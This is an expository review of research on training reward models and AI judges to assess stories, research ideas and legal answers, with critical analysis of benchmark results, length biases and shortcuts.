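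Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored only 58% as a judge without training on votes, so the training added about 20 percentage points. Story votes evidently contain a consistent pattern that small models need training to predict. The trained models' 5-point lead over Claude is less secure, since a current general model might match them without any story votes. But a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the test stories have been public since 2023 and may be in its training data.

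### From human stories to machine-written ones

Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and scored them with the Llama reward model. They asked 46 readers in the US and UK to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 readers per pair. Readers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 43.6%. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) reported these figures as 57% and 41%, and also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories.

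The 56% is not directly comparable with the 78% on Reddit, even though the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart. A Reddit label combines the votes of many readers, while the 56% counts individual readers, who often disagree. In the experiments with imitations of famous authors, general readers' agreement beyond chance was only 0.08, so two readers picked the same text about 54% of the time. If a share p of readers prefers the more popular text, two readers agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 0.54 when p is about 0.64. Even a perfect predictor of the majority would then match individual readers at most about 64% of the time. If the readers of these stories disagreed as much, the model achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over guessing. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about 40 pairs of stories.

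The researchers also ran their best model on the Writing Quality Benchmark, the five test sets used to evaluate the models trained on expert edits. The table compares their model with the best of those models.

| Test set | Who wrote the texts | Trained on Reddit votes | Trained on expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | People | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Language models | 53.8% | 51.0% |
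| Synthetic Mirror | A person and a language model | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| LAMP-test | Language models, some texts with human edits | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Art or Artifice | One person and three language models | 47.2% | 80.6% |

One model learned from hobby fiction and the other from corrected machine-written paragraphs, yet they did equally well on Style Mimic. This is some evidence that part of what makes human prose good transfers from one kind of writing to another, although both models could have learned the same shortcut.

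The vote-trained model was close to chance wherever a language model wrote one or both of the texts. Its training data contained no machine-written stories, so it wasn't trained to favour or avoid machine prose as such. But a good judge of literature should prefer a prize-winning author's writing to GPT-4o's more than half the time. The emotional, introspective style that wins votes on Reddit may be common enough in machine prose to cancel the author's advantage. Training on human-written pairs keeps a model from learning to judge a text by whether a human or a machine wrote it, but it doesn't train the model to recognise what is wrong with machine writing.

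### StoryReward and stories made worse on purpose

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, included machine-written stories in training from the start. They built about 100,000 pairs in four ways.

| Method | Pairs | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership | 6,000 | A human story with more readers | A similar human story with fewer |
| Rewriting | 30,000 | A human story | The same story, damaged by a language model |
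| Guided continuation | 10,000 | A machine continuation based on the author's real one | A machine continuation written without it |
| Model verdict | About 54,000 | The machine story that a language model prefers | Another machine story for the same premise |

The readership pairs come mostly from Douban, a Chinese site where authors don't write to shared prompts, so GPT-4o wrote a premise that fitted two stories of the same genre or from the same author's column.

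For the rewritten pairs, a language model followed an instruction to change one thing in a human-written story, such as the ending. The result is still readable, but its plot, tone or logic is worse. Because the change is limited, most of the text is the same in both versions, as in the pairs of drafts and expert edits. But here only the rejected version contains machine writing, so a model can still use AI authorship as a shortcut.

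In early trials, Xia and colleagues trained directly on human stories against machine ones. The reward model learned to separate them very quickly and then performed poorly, which they attribute to the large gap in quality and to surface differences. To avoid this, they gave two language models the same opening and showed only one of them how the author had continued the story. Both continuations are machine-written, but the guided one can include the author's ideas. The researchers assumed that the guided version is better and that human stories are better than rewrites of them, and they checked each assumption on only 20 pairs.

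The StoryRMB test has 1,133 premises, each with one chosen story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Four language models ranked the machine-written candidates. If their rankings broadly agreed, the majority decided and people checked the result. Otherwise, people ranked the stories. For about 250 premises, the chosen story was written by a person.

GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%. The 8-billion-parameter version of StoryReward based on Qwen3 scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% before training. The version based on Llama 3.1 rose from 24.3% to 61.4%, so the same pairs gave very different results depending on the base model's prior ability. Skywork's general reward models scored between 31% and 33%. The reward model trained on expert edits scored 24.0%, the same as guessing. It had learned to judge single paragraphs, and sentence-level faults are probably a poor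 guide to which whole story has the better plot or characters. Its preferences may also conflict with those of the language models that helped label the test.

Most existing reward models did worse when the chosen story was written by a human, while StoryReward did better. Xia and colleagues interpret this as closer alignment with human preferences, but StoryReward could also have learned from the 30,000 rewritten pairs to prefer human prose. Language models supplied labels for both the training pairs and the test, so any preferences they share may also have raised StoryReward's score.

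Their last experiment is more convincing because neither explanation applies to it. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. The annotators ranked the Qwen-based StoryReward's top-scoring story above the one chosen by each of five general reward models in 68% to 75% of cases, and below it in 14% to 26%. Training on the constructed pairs therefore made the model better at best-of-N selection among stories from a single source. The researchers didn't include GPT-4o or a model trained on LitBench in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether constructed pairs are better than votes.

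### A test matched for length and correctness

General reward models may do badly on stories because they have mostly learned to find errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests this idea with WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising and formal documents. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. Automatic checks removed responses that had serious grammatical or factual errors or clearly departed from the prompt. Trained annotators then graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair qualified if the grades differed by at least 1 and at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better.

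| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral, 7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork, 8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork, 27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath, 7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1 on Qwen2.5, 7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1 on DeepSeek-Qwen, 14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 on DeepSeek-Qwen, 7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 56.8% | 50.3% |
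| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Untrained judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| o3 | Untrained judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The paper's summary compares 52.7%, the average of the four score-only models over both languages, with 81.8%, the score of a single reasoning reward model in English. The three reasoning models average about 65% over both languages, and two of them score no higher than RM-Mistral in English. AceMath also fits poorly in the score-only group because its developers built it to grade mathematics.

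The English results for AceMath and the larger Skywork model match in seven of the eight genres and in the average. Two unrelated models would rarely match so closely, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. This makes the 52.7% average less reliable and weakens the paper's conclusion that larger reward models are no better than small ones.

The pairs aren't as well matched for length as the description suggests. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Much of that difference comes from a few very long texts, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. A judge with a mild preference for longer texts could therefore beat chance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of these pairs and also describes them as matched for length. Users of either benchmark should first check how often the longer text wins.

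Scores also varied widely between genres, which the researchers take as a sign that models rely on crude heuristics specific to each genre. Some of this variation is sampling error. Their most striking range, from 18.2% to 81.8%, comes from Chinese poetry, where the percentages imply only 11 pairs, or between 2 and 9 correct answers. English scripts are a better example. Although there are only about 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on them, and several scored around 20%. The judges seem to share a preference that annotators don't have.

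The main result for developers is that general reward models that score well on ordinary tests can do little better than guessing when they compare two texts without obvious faults. This fits the results for models trained on forum votes, which soon learned to reject flawed answers but stopped improving on matters of taste.

### Whether written reasoning helps

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that a model may need to reason before it judges creative writing, but Fein and colleagues found the opposite on LitBench. Their generative reward model scored 78% when it answered with a single letter and 72% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. Larger base models raised the reasoning version's score only to 74%.

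The LitBench comparison is better controlled because it used the same pairs with and without reasoning, whereas the reward models in *Beyond Correctness* also differ in their base models and training data. The results for untrained judges in *Beyond Correctness* are consistent with LitBench's. Judges with special reasoning modes did no better on average than those without, and the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08.

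How a model learned to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons. The LitBench model was trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% on the test, so it may have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences too. RM-R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct verdicts, so it could develop any reasoning that led to them.

*EnGRICH*, by Li and colleagues, allows a closer comparison because it trains the same two base models in several ways and tests every version on LitBench. Each version writes a critique of both stories before giving its verdict.

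| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Imitating 12,000 human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rewards for correct verdicts | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Rewards for correct verdicts and sound critiques | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Training the two models to imitate critiques lowered their accuracy, even though people had written the critiques. Those critiques were of general chatbot answers, so part of the loss may come from the change of domain. Rewarding only correct verdicts made almost no difference. Li and colleagues point out that a judge with only two options often reaches the right verdict through a poor critique, which training then reinforces. Rewarding the content of the critique as well added 2 to 3 points over verdict rewards.

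The best of these versions scores more than 8 points below the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached with small models that generate no text. The training data explains much of this gap, since only a tenth of Li and colleagues' pairs came from LitBench. Training on more story votes improved the prediction of such votes much more than better reasoning did.

Reasoning also gave the RM-R1 family no advantage on LitBench. Its 14-billion-parameter version scored 65.1%, while UltraRM, an older model that only produces a score, reached 69.8%. The 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench is therefore an isolated result, and the evidence doesn't support a general rule that judges of stories should reason first. Reasoning can help if training rewards good reasons but can do harm if the model merely learns to sound like another critic.

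### Following instructions and pleasing readers

Models are much better at judging whether a text does what the user asked. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this with writing prompts that each contain five requirements on content, style, format or length. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer the full prompt, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements deleted. An answer to a prompt with more deletions should satisfy less of the original request, so the number of deletions ranks the answers without anyone reading them.

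A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on pairs made in the same way, put all five answers in the correct order for 78.0% of prompts, close to the 79.4% that human annotators achieved. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, used as a judge without training on these pairs, reached 78.7%. A general reward model from Skywork with 8 billion parameters scored only 45.3%.

These results don't conflict with the poor ones on stories, because these labels measure whether a text follows its instructions. Judges with quite different tastes will agree on whether a letter mentions the delivery date. A 2024 model that hadn't been trained on pairs labeled this way was already nearly as good as people at this task, so the pairs mainly help developers who want a small, cheap judge. Training on them gives a model no direct information about which of two stories is better when both follow their instructions.

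Newer general models have also overtaken some specialised judges on stories. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compares three judges with human annotators on 200 stories, using criteria from narrative theory such as whether the events form a complete and logical sequence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the annotators' median rating, compared with 0.25 for Selene and 0.30 for Prometheus, two smaller open models trained for evaluation. A single annotator's ratings correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two, so Gemini was about as reliable as one annotator.

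Training on readers' opinions can still help in an unusual domain. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reader reviews agreed with people about book-length stories better than GPT-4o did. It also reports that language models' ratings match human ones well for ranking story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately for individual stories. Errors on single stories partly cancel when a developer averages over hundreds of them, but not when a developer uses a judge to pick the best of 16 drafts, because each choice depends on the scores of individual stories.

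## Citations and journal rank as training for judging research ideas

Some of the judgements researchers make about one another's ideas are on public record. Researchers choose which earlier papers to cite, and leading journals accept only a few of the submissions they receive. Two 2026 papers used these records as training labels. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to papers in physics, computer science, mathematics and some smaller fields. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the standing of the journals that published articles in eight social sciences. Both labels are weak, since a good idea can go uncited or end up in a minor journal, but they are plentiful and easy to collect.

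### Pairs from citations, tiers from journals

Citation counts depend heavily on a paper's age and field, so Tong and colleagues compared only papers from the same subcategory and about the same date. They started from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024 and marked the more-cited paper in each pair as better. The gap had to be at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so a paper with 100 citations couldn't be paired with one with 75. The resulting dataset, SciJudgeBench, has 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them from physics. The judge model is given each paper's title, abstract and publication date.

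The 1,000 main test pairs share no papers with the training set and have wider citation gaps. The two papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count, as with 64 and 32. The wider gaps should make the test labels more reliable than the training labels, but they also make the test easier than choosing between two random papers on the same subject.

Gong and colleagues sorted articles into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair or limited) according to their journal, instead of pairing them. In management, for instance, the *Academy of Management Journal* is exceptional and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* is limited. They call publication records "institutional traces" because the records preserve the decisions of many editors and reviewers.

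A language model then condensed each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words. Each pitch gives the question, theory, approach and claimed contribution, but not the results, authors or journal. Because one model wrote every pitch, AI authorship can't reveal an article's tier. The training sets are small, with 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field. The test pitches come from articles published after June 2025, with 30 per tier in management and 50 per tier in each of the other fields.

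### How well the citation judge predicts citations

Tong and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation to train eight open models to pick the more-cited of two papers. They call the trained models Scientific Judge. A verdict counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper when the two are shown in either order, so random guessing scores 25% and always picking the first paper scores 0%.

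This rule makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its starting score is far below guessing, so the untrained model was probably choosing by position or failing to give a usable answer, and much of its gain may come from correcting that. The two Qwen3 models started well above 25%, so their gains better reflect improvement in judging papers. The table gives their accuracies before and after training.

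| Test | Pairs | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

On the main test, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reached 81.6% without training on citations, but the difference is within sampling error. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse on mathematics and physics. Training on citations therefore made a fairly small open model perform about as well as a much larger general one.

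The judge did as well on papers from 2025, for which the researchers collected citation counts in July 2026. Some of these papers appeared after the release of the Qwen3 models, so the models can't have seen them. On 194 pairs of such papers, the 30-billion-parameter model still improved from 69.6% to 81.4%.

Older base models did less well on the new papers. After training, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, released in September 2024, scored 81.5% on the main test but 73.9% on the 2025 papers. Its accuracy fell by 12 points in computer science and by less than 2 in physics. It may have memorized some of the older papers. But predicting citations in a fast-moving field probably also depends on which topics are popular at the time, and a model from 2024 has no information about which computer science topics were popular in 2025. If so, developers will have to keep replacing the base model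 of a citation judge, even if the preference it learned stays the same.

### Fields and labels the judge hadn't seen

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges only on the 75,530 computer science pairs. The accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved in every other field, from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. Part of the gain over the untrained model may again come from learning to ignore the order within each pair, so a judge trained on all fields is a more useful comparison. The table gives accuracies on the physics pairs.

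| Base model | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27.1% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.8% | 66.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 56.2% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |

For the two largest Qwen2.5 models, training on only the computer science pairs worked almost as well as training on the full dataset, which includes nearly 600,000 physics pairs. The other models scored 7 to 14 points higher with the full dataset. Model size is a plausible explanation, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time and may behave like a smaller model. But these are single training runs, and the two model families also differ in other ways.

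The judge correctly predicted more citations for a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm than for one on generating training instructions. Part of its reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer, while data pipelines change often. This preference for broadly useful methods might transfer, since it would apply in physics too.

The evidence from biology is much weaker. The 30-billion-parameter judge, trained on all the arXiv fields, gained 5.6 points on biology preprints, or nine pairs out of 160. It reached only 70.6% accuracy, even though the citation gaps in these pairs were wider than in the main test.

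The researchers also replaced citations with two other labels. The first was the average reviewers' score at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The judge scored 88.5%, but on very easy pairs. The researchers kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, and dropped any on which the reviewers were unsure or disagreed. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The result shows that training on citations helps a judge separate papers that reviewers loved from papers they thought very poor, but it is little evidence about how the judge would do on middling submissions that divide reviewers.

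The second was Altmetric's score for attention in news, social media, policy documents and similar sources, on which the judge improved by 8.2 points. Popular topics get more citations and more online attention, so the two criteria are fairly similar.

### How well models predict journal tiers

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their models to output the correct tier without reasoning first. In management, the best of four models, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, placed 59.2% of pitches in the right tier, compared with 25% by chance. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members also rated eight pitches each, and their majority verdict was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches that didn't end in a tie. Eleven general reasoning models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%.

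These figures overstate how much better the trained models are at judging ideas. A judge that puts every pitch in one tier scores 25%, even if it could rank them perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the "limited" tier. The experts had the same problem to a lesser degree, agreeing moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on their exact tiers. Unlike the experts, who had seen no labelled examples, the trained models had seen 4,479 showing the boundaries between tiers.

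A model can compare two pitches without knowing where one tier ends and the next begins. General models did this quite well. On 300 pairs, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, and GPT-4.1 76.0%. Training GPT-4.1 on the management tiers raised its score by about 8 points, to 84.3%. On the four-tier task, training raised the three smaller models' scores by more than 30 points. Most of that larger gain probably comes from learning the boundaries between tiers.

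The best accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology has more standardised publication conventions, which make its labels less noisy. Another possible explanation is that a model could predict a psychology paper's tier from its topic without assessing the idea. The strong tier includes the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* and *Psychological Methods*, the fair tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the limited tier includes journals on religion, reproduction and infancy. The public administration journals overlap more in subject, so this shortcut would be less useful there.

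The errors in economics fit this explanation. The best model in that field was right more than 90% of the time when it rated a pitch fair or limited. Those tiers contain specialist journals on health economics, economic history, agriculture and culture. But it identified only 46% of the exceptional pitches, which come from five journals that publish on every topic.

Gong and colleagues argue that their trained models don't rely on surface cues, because models without this training score close to chance even though their pretraining data probably included text about journal prestige. But the trained models could still be using topic as a shortcut. Training on the labels would teach a model that happiness research counts as "fair" in this dataset, which it couldn't have learned beforehand. A test with pitches matched by topic could settle the question.

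The models' confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy. Across the eight fields and three model types, the most confident tenth of predictions was right 94.6% of the time on average. The researchers propose using the models to sort submissions so that human reviewers can spend their time on the uncertain ones. But if the confidence comes from recognising topics, papers on familiar subjects would get fast decisions.

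### Management-trained models in seven other fields

Gong and colleagues also took models trained only on management pitches and tested them in the other seven fields. The three smaller models were GPT-4.1-nano and two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Target field | Best model trained on that field | GPT-4.1 trained on management | Smaller models trained on management |
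|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 43.5% | 30.0–32.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 43.5% | 36.0–38.0% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% | 29.0–33.0% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 35.0% | 33.5–38.5% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 40.0% | 37.0–41.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 39.0% | 30.0–31.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 33.0% | 25.0–25.5% |
| Mean | 65.3% | 37.9% | 32.4–33.3% |

Little of the training carried over to new fields. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models, improved on chance by about a third as much as it does when trained on the target field, and the smaller models by about a fifth as much. In a new field, the smaller models did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that averaged 34.3% across all eight fields when prompted, with no training on tiers.

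The researchers conclude that larger models recover more of a signal that the fields share. GPT-4.1 had the highest average accuracy, although it had the lowest accuracy of the four models in management itself (55.0%). Its advantage comes from four of the seven fields, and the comparison doesn't include an untrained GPT-4.1, which might also have done better than the smaller models. Among the three smaller models, size made almost no difference.

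Model size also mattered when the researchers shortened the management pitches to 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently come to depend on the format of its training data.

Much of the failure may again come from where the models place the boundaries between tiers. In all seven fields, the management-trained models used "strong" too often and "limited" too rarely. Older training data leads to a similar problem. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. It also used "exceptional" about 50% too often, presumably because standards for the top journals had risen. A model can rank ideas sensibly and still misplace the boundaries, because these depend on the field and the year.

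This may be why Tong and colleagues report much better transfer. Their judges compare two papers from the same subcategory and date, so the comparison doesn't depend on how good a physics paper has to be to count as "strong". Physics and computer science also use the same label rule, whereas each social science has its own list of journals. Gong and colleagues didn't test the management-trained models on pairs from other fields, which would have shown how much of the models' ranking ability carries over.

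### What citations and journal tiers measure

Gong and colleagues criticise the use of citations because they take years to accumulate and also depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Someone deciding whether to pursue an idea can't see them yet. Acceptance by a journal, in contrast, records a decision that experts made at the time. Tong and colleagues treat citations as the verdict of a research community, formed as researchers respond to one another's work over a long time. But they also call citations an imperfect signal, because some papers that later become influential receive few citations at first.

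Two further tests address the objection that citations only reflect fame and topic. The first uses 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair by the same computer science professor and from the same quarter of the year and subcategory. The second uses 245 pairs on closely related topics, as measured by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The two Qwen3 judges still improved by 8.3 to 11.8 points over their untrained versions, so fame and broad topic can't explain all of the gain. But two papers by one professor can have different co-authors and appear at conferences of different standing, and papers on related topics can differ in how fashionable their approach is.

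Tong and colleagues prompt the judge to say which paper has the higher citation count, and its reasoning covers publication dates and "citation momentum" as well as the merits of the work. The judge is therefore predicting citations, and its verdicts reflect quality only to the extent that good papers are cited more.

Journal tiers are also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Reviewers judge the whole paper, so a modest idea with excellent data may reach a higher tier than a better idea with poor data. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to limit how accurate any judge of ideas can be. Tiers also depend on where authors choose to submit, and the records leave out ideas that every journal rejected. Every article in a journal gets the same label, even though their quality varies.

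The tiers aren't independent of citations either. In the seven fields other than management, the researchers checked the experts' proposed tiers against journal rankings and citation measures such as the impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Tiers avoid the chance variation in a single paper's citation count but still partly reflect which kinds of work get cited. Neither group tested its models on the other's labels. The closest thing to such a test is the ICLR scores, which suggest that the two kinds of verdict agree when the difference in quality is very large.

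### Reinforcement learning or direct fine-tuning

Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning with written reasoning, while Gong and colleagues used direct fine-tuning, which they found worked much better. In management, their reasoning models reached 40.3%, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the four models that output a tier directly. They argue that expert judgement is largely tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than from writing out reasons.

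That may be part of the answer, but their version of reinforcement learning had other disadvantages. The reward was 1 for the correct tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided that the reasoning supported the final label. Suppose the model has no idea which of the four tiers is right. Answering "exceptional" then earns

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.325$$

on average, while answering "strong", which has a neighbour on each side, earns

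$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0.3 = 0.40.$$

The reward therefore pushes an uncertain model towards the two middle tiers, but the test gives no credit for near misses.

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only answers that the model already produces, so a model that never answers "limited" is never rewarded for it. Direct fine-tuning avoids this problem by supplying the correct label for every example. Gong and colleagues reduced it in reinforcement learning by giving the model hints during training on pitches it usually got wrong. Still, 4,479 pitches are few for a method that relies only on the model's own successes and failures.

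Pairs suit reinforcement learning better because there are only two possible answers, and the model produces both often enough to learn from either. Tong and colleagues also had about 160 times as many examples. But they didn't compare reasoning with direct fine-tuning on the same pairs, so their results don't show that reasoning helped. On Reddit stories, a judge that answered with a single letter did better than one trained to explain itself first. This supports Gong and colleagues, although the second judge learned its reasoning by imitation. On this evidence, direct fine-tuning is the safer choice for a developer with a few thousand graded texts. It is also much cheaper. Gong and colleagues spent about $10 per field to fine-tune GPT-4.1-nano, while their reinforcement learning took days on eight processors.

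### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues used their 4-billion-parameter judge to train models, called Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight titles and abstracts for follow-up work. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas. Each idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so an idea with five wins gets 5/7. Training used 4,000 of these highly cited papers.

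The trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea beat its untrained version's idea in 81.5% of cases for 200 papers not used in training, and in 83.0% of cases for papers published after the training period. However, AI models judged these ideas, not people. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 to predict which idea would be cited more, and took the majority vote.

When the judge was the same 4-billion-parameter model without citation training, the idea generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of contests on the two sets of papers. Training the judge on citations raised these win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points. If an untrained generator would win half its contests, most of the improvement came from optimising against any reasonable judge.

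The panel's votes are also uncertain evidence of better ideas. Tong and colleagues support using the panel by citing its accuracy on SciJudgeBench, where it predicted citations correctly for 84.4% of real pairs. But published abstracts describe completed work, while a generated abstract can contain any claim, and they note that nobody carried out the proposed research. Training against one language model may also favour ambitious wording that other language models rate highly.

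In another comparison, Scientific Thinker's ideas won 54.2% of contests against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training. The same three models also judged the contests. The trained model beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro, with a win rate of 43.0%.

### Research proposals and individual researchers

Other researchers have used the citation judge on texts unlike its training data. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses the 30-billion-parameter version to compare machine-written research proposals with reconstructed proposals that the US National Science Foundation had funded. The prompt tells the judge to assume that the funded proposal appeared first, which may bias the verdicts towards it because papers collect citations over time. The win rate measures predicted citations, and the judge's accuracy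 on abstracts of finished papers doesn't establish that it can predict citations for proposals.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher compared 15 pairs of proposals, which the system used to adapt a judge to that person, and then 10 more pairs for testing. The scores give more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. The adapted system scored 64.4% when it started from the citation judge, 58.3% from Auto-J, a general judge, and 66.7% from MLR-Judge, which grades proposals against written criteria. It scored 69.3% from the group's own starting point. With only 70 test pairs, these differences are too small to rank the judges reliably.

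Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. A judge trained on citations or journal tiers gives both the same verdict, so it must be wrong for one of them. More citation data wouldn't solve this, because the labels combine the preferences of many people.

Developers can also ask researchers to compare proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected judgements on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals from experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. The paper kept only labels that the researchers were strongly confident about, and estimates human agreement at 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, about the most that guessing would usually achieve on a test of this size. General models do much better at predicting citations, but those tests use finished work and pairs chosen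 for their large citation gaps. A high score on them is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would choose between two proposals that experienced researchers consider worth discussing.

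## Legal answers scored against a reference

Many legal questions leave less room for reasonable disagreement than research proposals do, because a statute, a court's judgment or an examiner's model solution already contains the answer. Developers can grade responses by how well they match this reference answer, then turn the grades into preference pairs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this twice in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, once to build a test for reward models and once to build training data.

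### Rubrics and the gap rule

The test, LegalRewardBench, has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The pairs cover 41 tasks on five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from a case file), analysis (identifying what the parties dispute), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment). About 30 language models generated the answers.

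Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, based on the reference answer, the task and the relevant law. Fixed rules or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored each answer out of 100. A pair of answers qualified if the chosen one scored at least 10% higher than the rejected one and ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law compared the pairs, and Huang and colleagues kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic label. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, or 84% with ties excluded.

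In one question, a man practised medicine without a licence, and the reference answer is a sentence of 16 months. The rubric takes off one point for each month of error, so a prediction of 18 months scores 98 and one of 30 months scores 86. A judge model that doesn't have the reference must work out which of two plausible sentences is closer to it.

Reward models may be able to score well on this test by preferring longer answers. The chosen answers are a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long in the decision tasks. The four Skywork reward models in the comparison all did better on analysis and decision, where the chosen answers are much longer, than on knowledge, where the lengths are almost equal. The tasks differ in other ways too, and the paper doesn't report how often the chosen answer is the longer one.

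### General reward models on legal answers

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%, without any training as a judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 83.7%. The best fine-tuned reward models, one generative and one that only produces a score, reached 78.3% and 78.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

That comparison mixes the effects of training and model size, since none of the fine-tuned models has more than 8 billion parameters. The results also allow a fairer comparison between each reward model and its own base model prompted as a judge.

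| Base model | Prompted as a judge | Trained on general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 75.7% | 78.3% (Nemotron), 78.1% (Skywork V2) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% (Skywork V2), 68.9% (RewardBench 2), 67.0% (older Skywork) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65.8% | 68.2% (RM-R1) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% (Skywork V2) |

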